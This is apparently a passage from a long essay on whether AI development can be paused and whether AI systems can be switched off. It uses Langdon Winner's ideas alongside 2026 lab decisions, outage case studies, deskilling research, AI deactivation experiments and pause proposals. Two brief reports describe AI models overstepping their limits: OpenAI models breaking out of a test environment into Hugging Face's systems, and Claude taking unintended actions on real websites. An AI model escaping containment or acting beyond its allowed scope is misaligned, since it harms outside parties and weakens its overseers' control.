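The employees' letter does not settle this. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). The letter's text, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone, and asks for the tools to slow down together. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. A company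 would have reason to endorse it in either game, because waiting together is better than building together in both.

OpenAI's 2025 rule says the company may relax its safeguards if a rival does so. That condition makes sense in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the company would have no reason to keep burdensome safeguards in the first place unless somebody forced it to.

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 doesn't fit either game well. In July its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company then spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behavior, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.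 OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before this announcement, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI therefore kept its run on hold when it knew that a leading rival was going ahead, whereas a developer in that position would build in both versions of the example.

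The likely explanation is that an unsafe model can hurt the company that builds it, whatever its rivals do. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. OpenAI also faced political pressure. TechSpot notes that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down.

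Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because of safety concerns. These decisions show that a leading company can hold back without a law or an agreement. But the delays were short, and no leading company has yet held back for a year. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the earlier Astra model was late by "a certain number of weeks", and OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model in mid-November.

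On September 29 the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord doesn't require anyone to slow down, but reliable audits could help in an assurance game, since a company that can trust reports about its rivals has less reason to fear that they are secretly racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, audits would help only if somebody punished companies for failing them.

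### The United States and China

The evidence about governments is thinner. President Trump said after talks with President Xi in November 2026 that the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In China's account, people should always control AI, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither government gave up anything by making these statements, so leaders who intended to race could have made them too.

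The atomic bomb shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can start a race. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. Roosevelt's government eventually set up the Manhattan Project to build the bomb before Germany could. The historian G. Pascal Zachary points out in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) that Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

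The project continued even after American investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the United States had other reasons to want the weapon, including the war with Japan. In the terms of the example, building alone now looked better than waiting. The United States did end up with a nuclear rival, but it was the Soviet Union rather than Germany.

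The belief that China is building advanced AI is plainly true, unlike the belief about Germany. Nobody knows whether China would continue at the same pace if the United States offered to slow down under an agreement that both sides could verify. Amodei doubts that anyone could persuade authoritarian governments to stop. He may be right, but neither country is publicly known to have made the other such an offer.

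### Technologies that people held back

When Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many people expected cloned babies to follow. Almost thirty years later, nobody has produced good evidence of one. Dozens of countries forbid human reproductive cloning, although the United States has no federal ban. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so some laboratories could probably attempt human cloning, and a secret attempt would be hard to detect. A technology is therefore not inevitable just because many groups could develop it and outsiders would struggle to check whether they were doing so.

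Cloning is also a poor guide to AI because hardly anyone would gain from it. Most attempts to clone animals fail, infertile couples have safer options, and no company or army falls behind because a rival has cloned a child. Editing the genes of embryos is a closer comparison, since some parents might want it to prevent disease. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and a court sent him to prison for three years. Other scientists did not rush to follow him after he broke the rule.

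Biological weapons resemble AI more closely because governments have thought these weapons could win wars. President Nixon gave them up in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and a treaty banned them in 1972. The treaty had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons program for about two decades. This supports Amodei's doubts about agreements with authoritarian governments. Nixon's decision also shows that a country could stop alone without disaster, though the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that expects AI to decide future wars would probably feel less secure about stopping.

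Some predictions help to prevent what they predict. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Fear of that future led governments to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and to inspect one another's nuclear plants. A warning that others will build AI could also encourage an agreement, and *Pacing the Frontier* uses the warning this way. The same belief about rivals can support either racing them or reaching an agreement with them, depending on whether the speaker assumes governments can change the race.

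### Why the forecast may be true anyway

People who think that AI is inevitable can answer that most of these technologies had few capable developers or offered little profit, and that AI has many developers and could be enormously profitable. Suppose that each of several rivals has only a 10% chance of building a risky model, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one builds is

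1 − 0.9ⁿ

where n is the number of rivals. With three rivals it is 27%, with four it is 34% and with ten it is 65%. A developer who builds when the chance exceeds 29% would therefore wait if it had three rivals and build if it had four. Nobody needs to have exaggerated anything, and each rival, taken alone, would probably have waited.

Falling costs add to the number of rivals. O'Neill and colleagues report that the smallest model able to solve a given hard problem has been halving in size about every three months. If that continued for two years, the model would be 256 times smaller. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) expects open models, which anyone can download and run, to approach the capability of today's best models. A developer that has published such a model cannot take back the copies. Verification is also difficult, because the same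 chips can train a dangerous model or serve ordinary customers, and a building full of them looks much the same from outside in either case.

This is a strong case for expecting today's abilities to spread, whatever anyone says about them, but a weaker one for abilities that no model has yet. O'Neill and colleagues also report that the computing used to train leading models doubled every five or six months from 2010 to 2024. At that rate it grows at least 16-fold in two years, so the first developer to reach a new level will probably need an exceptional number of the latest chips. Rivals also don't decide independently, because they rely on a small number of chip factories, and a restriction on supply could slow many of them at once. Amodei himself proposes to hold back authoritarian countries "for a few years" by denying them chips and the machines that make them. He thinks this would give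 democratic countries time to build powerful AI more carefully.

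## Apraxia: why systems that everything depends on are hard to switch off

Even if governments managed to hold back new AI models, they would still have to decide what to do about the models people already use. A hospital or bank that relies on a system may suffer badly without it, and the people in charge may conclude that nobody can ever switch it off. Winner calls this danger apraxia, a medical term for the inability to perform coordinated movements, such as those needed to button a shirt, even though the muscles work. In a technical system, apraxia occurs when one significant link fails and the whole system "stops or is thrown into chaos."

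### Veblen's warning and Winner's addition

Winner credits the American economist Thorstein Veblen with first stating the problem in this form. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), Veblen described industry as a set of interlocking mechanical processes, each of which works properly only if the rest do. He argued that as production became more specialized and standardized, the system could tolerate less disturbance. He expected businessmen to cause this disturbance by holding back output to keep prices up. He called this practice "sabotage" and warned that even the usual amount of it might soon cause "a fatal collapse".

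Veblen's argument leaves out the precautions people take when they know a part can fail. One of Winner's examples is the blackout of November 1965, when a single badly set relay near Niagara Falls tripped and about 30 million people in the United States and Canada lost power for up to 13 hours. Power companies then set up a council to coordinate reliability across the continent. An even larger blackout followed in 2003, but the fatal collapse has not happened.

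Winner adds a political claim to Veblen's technical one. He says people who fear a breakdown come to feel "a moral imperative" to keep every major system in good order, and regard any tampering by nonexperts as malicious. Germany's generals argued this way in 1914, when they told the Kaiser that changing the mobilization plan would leave the army in chaos. Winner compares the fear of apraxia to the fear of the state of nature, the lawless condition that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes used to argue for obeying almost any government. Hobbes's argument protects bad governments too, just as the fear of a blackout can protect a badly run grid.

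The two claims need different evidence. Records of outages can show whether one fault spreads through a system. Finding out whether fear protects the system from criticism requires looking at what people demanded and changed after it failed.

### From dependence to a ban on switching off

The argument that a system has become impossible to switch off has four steps:

1. People rely on the system for functions that matter.
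2. Each function can wait only so long before serious harm begins.
3. No other machine or person can take over within that time.
4. So switching the system off would do serious harm.

The number of users is a poor guide to the second and third steps. A ventilator can be interrupted for a few minutes at most, a payroll for several days and a market forecast perhaps for weeks. If a hospital laboratory can manage for four hours without its computers, and its staff need two hours to set up a paper system, a sudden failure does little harm. But the same failure is an emergency if everyone who knew the paper system has retired and training others takes a month.

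Even when sound, the argument that a system must keep running because people depend on it shows only that a sudden shutdown would be harmful. People who have a year's notice can buy a replacement or relearn a skill. Keeping a system running may also do more harm than stopping it. Dependence is itself a reason for more criticism, because if a hospital cannot survive without a supplier, somebody ought to ask why it has no other.

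### Four breakdowns

An accidental outage is a harsh test of dependence because it comes without notice, but it is usually short and people put off their work, expecting the system to come back, which makes the test milder.

| Breakdown | Extent | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | About 99% back within ten days |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |
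| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Many cloud services run from Virginia | About 14.5 hours for most services |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, September 2026 | Some users of all three | Under four hours |

CrowdStrike sells security software to large organizations. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the program that checks updates let the faulty one through, and that the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of the affected machines ran critical services, and airlines canceled thousands of flights. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* cites an estimate of more than $5 billion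 in losses for Fortune 500 companies. Delta's chief executive put the airline's cost alone at $500 million, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online*.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little over an hour, but recovery took much longer because the crashed computers could not receive a repair over the internet and somebody had to work on each one directly. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) dates the return of about 99% of them to July 29.

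Hospitals recovered faster than that. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. About 58% of the disrupted services recovered within 6 hours, but 8% were out for more than 48. At least a fifth were services that directly affect patients, such as systems for viewing scans or monitoring a fetus. Tully and colleagues measured the disruptions remotely, over the internet, so they could not see how well staff coped. They say that hospitals often prepare poorly for working without computers, and that medical errors are more likely when staff have to work that way.

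The Iberian blackout began at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. The cascade of failures took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. The blackout closely resembles the medical condition apraxia, because generators had disconnected from the grid and operators had to bring them back in the right order. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had its first substation running again within about ten minutes, using power from France. Hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power also helped, Balkan Green Energy News reports. By 7 the next morning, Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of demand.

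Authorities reported eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared all deaths with the number expected without it. They estimate that 167 more people than expected died in Spain by the end of the second day after the blackout, with a plausible range from 28 to 300, mostly women aged 85 or over. They found no clear increase in Portugal. Spain also had no clear increase over the whole week, possibly because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Four of the eight reported deaths came from makeshift sources of light, heat or power, such as candles and generators, which can be more dangerous than going without.

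The Amazon outage is the clearest case of one small fault spreading. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the record that other computers use to find DynamoDB, a database service. Two copies of the same program were updating the record, and the one running late replaced the new version with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old version as out of date, which left the record empty.

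Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but by then the system that manages Amazon's servers had built up more work than it could clear. Amazon had no established procedure for that, and most services took nearly twelve more hours to return to normal. Even so, servers already running kept running, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could use them.

### Single links and expert inquiries

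These cases support the claim that interdependent systems can fail through one link, but not every breakdown happens that way. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the Iberian blackout to many interacting factors, including poor voltage control and uneven practices among power stations, so no single repair would have made the grid safe. The failure stopped near the French border and barely affected the rest of Europe. How far a failure spreads depends partly on whether engineers have made it possible to disconnect the damaged part.

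The political claim has mixed support. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of its main software, but the company sent the type of update that later failed to all of them at once, so as to keep up with new attacks. It had kept a risky practice for the sake of safety. But after the failures at CrowdStrike and Amazon, fear of another breakdown led people at both companies to change the system. CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages and let customers choose when to install them. Amazon went further and switched off the faulty record-keeping programs worldwide until it could fix them.

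The official inquiry into the Iberian blackout is closer to what Winner describes. Its 49 members came from grid operators, regional coordination centers and regulators, and they recommended better monitoring, control and coordination. It made sense to appoint specialists, since few outsiders understand voltage control. But such a panel is unlikely to ask whether homes and clinics should depend less on the grid. The public was less deferential, and Spaniards argued fiercely about whether to close their nuclear power stations as planned.

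### When chatbots fail together

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that all three rarely go down at once. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' records and found that the three services' problems overlapped for 93 minutes. Grok's outage lasted longest, at 3 hours and 37 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed a failure at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to "impacted compute partners". Nobody has established a common cause.

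Other outages have also been short. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) records 4 hours and 24 minutes of errors for some users, and Anthropic's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026) reports a 45-minute disruption in June. The models run in their providers' data centers, so nobody has to repair customers' computers one by one, as people had to after the CrowdStrike update. But one fault can reach every customer at once.

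In early September OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had been available 99.64% of the time over 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for Claude's website. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* converts these figures to about 8 and 13 hours without service. At that rate ChatGPT would be down for about 32 hours a year, while the average American household loses electricity for about 2, excluding major storms. News reports of the September failures mention interrupted work but no closed hospitals or grounded aircraft. People may complain about AI outages, but they evidently tolerate a level of reliability they would not accept from a power company.

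### How far work already depends on AI

Complaints are a rough sign of growing dependence. On Downdetector, a site where users report faults, Claude drew almost none in early 2025 and 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. But complaints also rise when a service becomes less reliable, and the article partly blames surges in demand and new releases. The typical daily number of complaints about ChatGPT fell by almost half in the year to April 2026, although more than 900 million people were using it each week.

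Anthropic itself may be the most dependent company. In October 2026 the news site Infobae reported a securities filing in which Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This figure is a poor guide to other businesses, because a company that sells a coding model has unusual reasons to use it and is the least likely to lose access to it. The figure also measures new work, so it doesn't show what would fail if Claude stopped. The programs Claude had already written would keep running, whereas a factory stops almost as soon as its electricity does.

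Dependence becomes dangerous when people need a system to repair it. Amazon's engineers had this problem in 2025 because some of their repair tools relied on the database that had failed. An AI company could face the same problem if its engineers no longer understood their code well enough to fix an outage without the model. Anthropic seems not to have reached that point. On November 23, 2026, errors affected all of its main models and its coding tool at once, and IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) shows that staff put a fix in place within 18 minutes. However, they may have had separate access to a working model, and an unfamiliar fault would be a harder test.

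Regulators have started to treat dependence on technology suppliers as a risk in its own right. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for financial firms since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. European supervisors may also oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The law shares the concern Winner describes, since it aims to keep banks running, but it draws the opposite conclusion, that firms must prepare to do without a supplier.

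A backup plan may fail in practice, so Ticong recommends testing it by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. The test can also show how much people rely on that model. Employees should be able to finish the same task with the backup without asking for new permissions or rebuilding their instructions.

### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors do worse without AI after getting used to it.

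In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use, counting only those that doctors did without it. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). If patients in the two periods were alike, then for about 60 of every 1,000 patients, doctors were missing adenomas they would have found before AI was introduced. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

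But the two groups of patients may have differed, since they weren't randomly assigned, and the season or some other change at the centers could have contributed to the decline. The decline could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study also cannot show whether the doctors would regain their skill if the AI were removed.

Some loss of skill might be worthwhile if AI improves the examinations overall, as randomized trials had suggested it does. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2026 paper from Norway, points out that later studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this. A health service could therefore end up with less skilled doctors and little improvement in detection.

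The argument about switching off depends more on how much skill is lost than on whether any is lost. These doctors still found most of what they had found before, so a hospital could withdraw the software tomorrow and go on examining patients, though some patients' health would suffer. A profession would be in more trouble if its new members had only ever worked with AI, because they would have no earlier skill to return to, and the older colleagues who could teach them would be retiring.

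### One model, one company or all AI

AI companies routinely retire old models. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice and usually has a newer model ready to replace the old one. Users' attachment to a model can delay its retirement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but after protests it restored access for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. These retirements show that nobody needs a particular model for long, but they are weak evidence that people can do without the company, because most customers move to its next model.

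Companies can also disconnect a model from part of the world. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The decision made its testing less realistic but took nothing away from customers, which helps explain why it was easy.

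In all these cases a company switched off something of its own. The ease with which developers do this doesn't prove that anyone else can. Winner warns against confusing interdependence with dependence, since an electricity or telephone company can cut off one customer with little effect on itself, while the customer may be helpless. Likewise, an AI developer can withdraw a model that its users would have kept. A business that wants to stop using AI may find that its suppliers and software now depend on its use.

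Doing without one company is harder than doing without one model, but users can switch to a rival. Someone who only types questions can do so in minutes. A business that has built a model into its software has to connect to another provider, and may have to rewrite its instructions and test the results. In an early example, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 after the data protection authority objected to its use of personal data. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. But some of them probably got around the block, and few businesses had built AI into their daily operations by then.

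A second supplier is also less of a safeguard than the reliability figures suggest. If ChatGPT is down 0.36% of the time and Claude 0.6%, and their failures are unrelated, both would be down together for

0.0036 × 0.006 × 129,600 minutes ≈ 2.8 minutes

in 90 days. On September 3 they had problems together for 93 minutes. The comparison is rough, because many users could still get through during that time, and one bad morning could be a coincidence. But the services may share cloud suppliers, and outsiders can seldom tell which. Notebookcheck suggests keeping a smaller model on one's own computer, which works without the internet but less well. A permanent closure would raise a further problem of capacity. If ChatGPT shut down, its rivals would need chips and electricity for hundreds of millions of extra users when both are already scarce.

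Having many interchangeable models makes it easier to stop one of them but harder to stop AI in general. If one company shut down, its customers would move to its rivals, and people who have downloaded open models could keep running them whatever any company decided. If a government stopped them all, the only substitutes would be people and older software. Some work, such as colonoscopy, could return to these quickly. Other work would have to wait while employers hired and trained staff, and a business whose programs AI had written might struggle to find anyone who understood them. Most proposals to pause AI avoid this difficulty because they would stop companies from training more powerful models but leave the existing ones running.

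## Winner's remedies compared with proposals to pause AI

Unlike most supporters of an AI pause, Winner wanted people to temporarily disconnect systems they already used so they could learn how those systems affected them. He came to this idea after listing more ordinary reforms and losing confidence in them.

### Rules for designing technology

Near the end of the 1977 book, Winner gives the recommendations he thinks readers will expect. Nonexperts should be able to understand how a technology is built. Engineers should make systems that people can change, so that none leaves a permanent mark on the way people live. A technology should be judged worse if it makes people more dependent than another would. The people who will use a technology or live with its effects should take part in planning and controlling it.

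Large AI models do badly on the first rule, since even their developers cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. The other rules can conflict, and Winner gives no order of priority. A hospital that downloads an open model depends less on any one company, but the developer cannot recall downloaded copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Winner also doubts that the list would achieve much, and admits that it has "overtones of utopianism and unreality". Existing technologies take up the available space and money, so better designs tend to become minor additions. No one knows how to build a different kind of technology for a different kind of life, either. The historian Lewis Mumford had suggested a return to small-scale crafts, but Winner replies that the world that supported them has vanished. He cites the 1960s counterculture as a warning. Its members believed that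 a change of outlook would change society. Managers began to wear bell-bottoms and medallions, he says, but the main technical systems carried on as before.

### Disconnecting a system to study it

Winner calls his alternative epistemological Luddism, after epistemology, the study of knowledge. It has four steps:

1. A group chooses a technology that its members depend on, such as the car, television or telephone.
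2. They agree in advance to do without it for a time.
3. They record what happens. Winner expects something like an addict's withdrawal, and he treats the discomforts, habits and new "needs" that appear as "prime data".
4. They decide whether to take the technology back, and on what terms.

The last step allows people to bring back AI for some uses and not others. Reporters who gave it up for a month might find that they missed it for transcribing interviews but wrote better first drafts without it. They could then go back to using it only for transcription.

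A school or public agency could do the same by disconnecting an important link and studying the results, which Winner expects to include "some variety of chaos and confusion". An engineer would want to know how to restore the service. Winner also wants people to ask what the institution is for and whether its equipment suits that purpose.

The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Winner credits them with two sensible tests of a machine, whether it improves the product and whether it improves the work. But he says he is not proposing to take a sledgehammer to anything, and he rules out any act that would endanger life or safety. He mostly wants to dismantle habits and routines rather than physical machinery.

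One of his suggestions is hard to reconcile with that promise. He says the best experiments require no direct action, because people could refuse to repair systems as they break down. He complains that cities keep expanding their freeways, sewers, water supplies and power networks to prop up a failing way of life. A city might learn something by letting a little-used freeway decay, but a failed power grid can kill people, as the Iberian blackout did. People also cannot agree in advance to a breakdown that comes at an unknown time, so this option omits the second step of his method.

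In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann gives a more modest reading of Winner's method, describing it as a set of small tests and thought experiments that jolt people into noticing arrangements they take for granted. He says Winner does not want to go back to nature and probably expects the way forward to involve more and better technologies. Nordmann quotes a 2020 interview that supports this reading, in which Winner suggests disconnecting for "a week, a month or so". Winner had for years asked his students to give up one technology for a week and write down what happened.

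This version is safe and practical, but it leaves out much of what the book proposed. A student who gives up a phone for a week learns about their own habits, but the whole university would have to take part to learn how far it relies on students having phones.

### Paid breaks from Facebook and ChatGPT

When he wrote the book, Winner knew of nobody who had practiced his method, except perhaps the social critic Paul Goodman. Economists have since tried something close to it. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid American Facebook users about $100 each to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the midterm elections. These users spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and felt slightly better. They used Facebook much less after the payments ended, so some of them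 seem to have reached Winner's fourth step unprompted.

A larger team repeated the experiment before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users. Some stayed away for six weeks and the rest for only the first week. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report that the longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. Both effects are very small. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found little or no effect on people's political views or their opinion of the other party. The fall in polarization in 2018 may therefore have depended on the year or the sample, and one trial of this kind is a weak basis for a general conclusion.

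Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a similar experiment on AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked users' chat histories for messages sent on other devices. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and reported meeting more people in person. The time they spent working did not measurably change.

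Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company. Some said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues instead of using AI. Few people who ask a chatbot for a recipe would think of it as replacing a call to a relative, so this is the kind of discovery Winner hoped for. These accounts also add to the surveys of young people, which could not show whether AI use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to AI use.

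The result is still tentative. The effect is small, and people who know they have given up AI may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. In the two-week group, 86% finished the study, compared with 74% in the one-day group, so the finishers in the two groups may have differed. About a fifth of the two-week finishers broke the rules at least once. All participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depend on it most.

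A much smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), followed Winner's third step more closely. Ten frequent users in South Korea worked for four days without language models and recorded in a diary each time they felt the urge to use one. They put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and worried about bothering colleagues with questions. A junior developer said he could not catch a bug. But several felt that their work during those days was more their own, and some reconsidered which skills their profession required. A graduate student, for example, decided that hers did not require writing code unaided.

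One student told Oh and colleagues that she would not have joined the study in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Volunteers can therefore avoid the test that would reveal the most. The participants also gave up AI while everyone around them kept using it, and one said that people who don't use it only lose out. Ten people giving up AI separately cannot show whether a laboratory would work well if all its members stopped together.

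The effects of withdrawing a tool are also harder to interpret than Winner suggests. If people do worse without it, the tool may have been helping them, or using it may have weakened them. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* describes experiments that distinguish between these explanations by including people who never had the tool. Participants who lost an AI assistant after 10 to 15 minutes did worse on later problems and gave up more often than those who had worked alone from the start. Without that comparison group, the researchers might have taken the drop as proof that the assistant was useful.

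### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's block of ChatGPT in April 2023 affected a whole country, including people who would never have volunteered to go without it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares the work of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the first four working days of the block with the same days the week before. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change, although they did slightly less routine work, such as closing simple bug reports. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work, and for two days they were about 10% more likely to record any output. This analysis replaced an early finding that Italian programmers' output fell by half for two days.

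*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and reached a different conclusion. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Novices gained the most productivity from access, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that novices did better without it.

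Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short, because programmers plan, write, test and revise over weeks. That is plausible, since a novice who can't consult ChatGPT may first finish the work they already know how to do and get stuck later. But the two teams also used different comparison countries and different measures of output, so the length of the period may not fully explain their disagreement. The block was incomplete in both studies, since programmers could still use GitHub Copilot or disguise their location.

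The block also had an unexpected effect on share trading. WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023) reports that the gap between what buyers offered for Italian shares and what sellers would accept widened while ChatGPT was unavailable. The underlying problem, that some investors knew more than others, worsened most at companies that few analysts followed. The researchers infer that small investors had been using ChatGPT to make sense of these companies.

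Italy's regulator was not trying to learn any of this, and it let the service return once OpenAI had responded to its privacy objections. The case is therefore a better example of a pause than of Winner's method, though few proposals to pause AI development include such a clear condition for ending the pause.

### Proposals to stop future models

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The signatories wanted companies to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company announced a pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company that year.

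The institute's statement of October 2025 was shorter and more demanding. Its signers, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and there was "strong public buy-in".

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They object in their complaint that no other industry may treat its unsafe products "as inevitable". They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and call several practices unlawful, including using AI systems to improve those same systems (Bot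 Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). As of mid-November, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to a slowdown because it would let officials limit how fast models' capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will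 have the majority.

The government may already have asked for a narrower pause in private. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt research on breaking encryption and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings, but they announced no pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) says that the agency disputed the reports three days later.

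### Who stops what, and until when

| Proposal | What would stop | Who decides | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's method | Use of an existing system | The people who use it | An agreed period, then a decision by the group |
| 2023 letter | Training of models beyond GPT-4 | AI companies, or governments if they refuse | At least six months |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Governments, by implication | Scientific consensus and public support |
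| 2026 lawsuit | New models from five companies | A California judge | The companies deal with the risks |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | A federal regulator | Approval |
| Reported NSA request | Most research on breaking encryption | The companies, at the agency's request | Not public |

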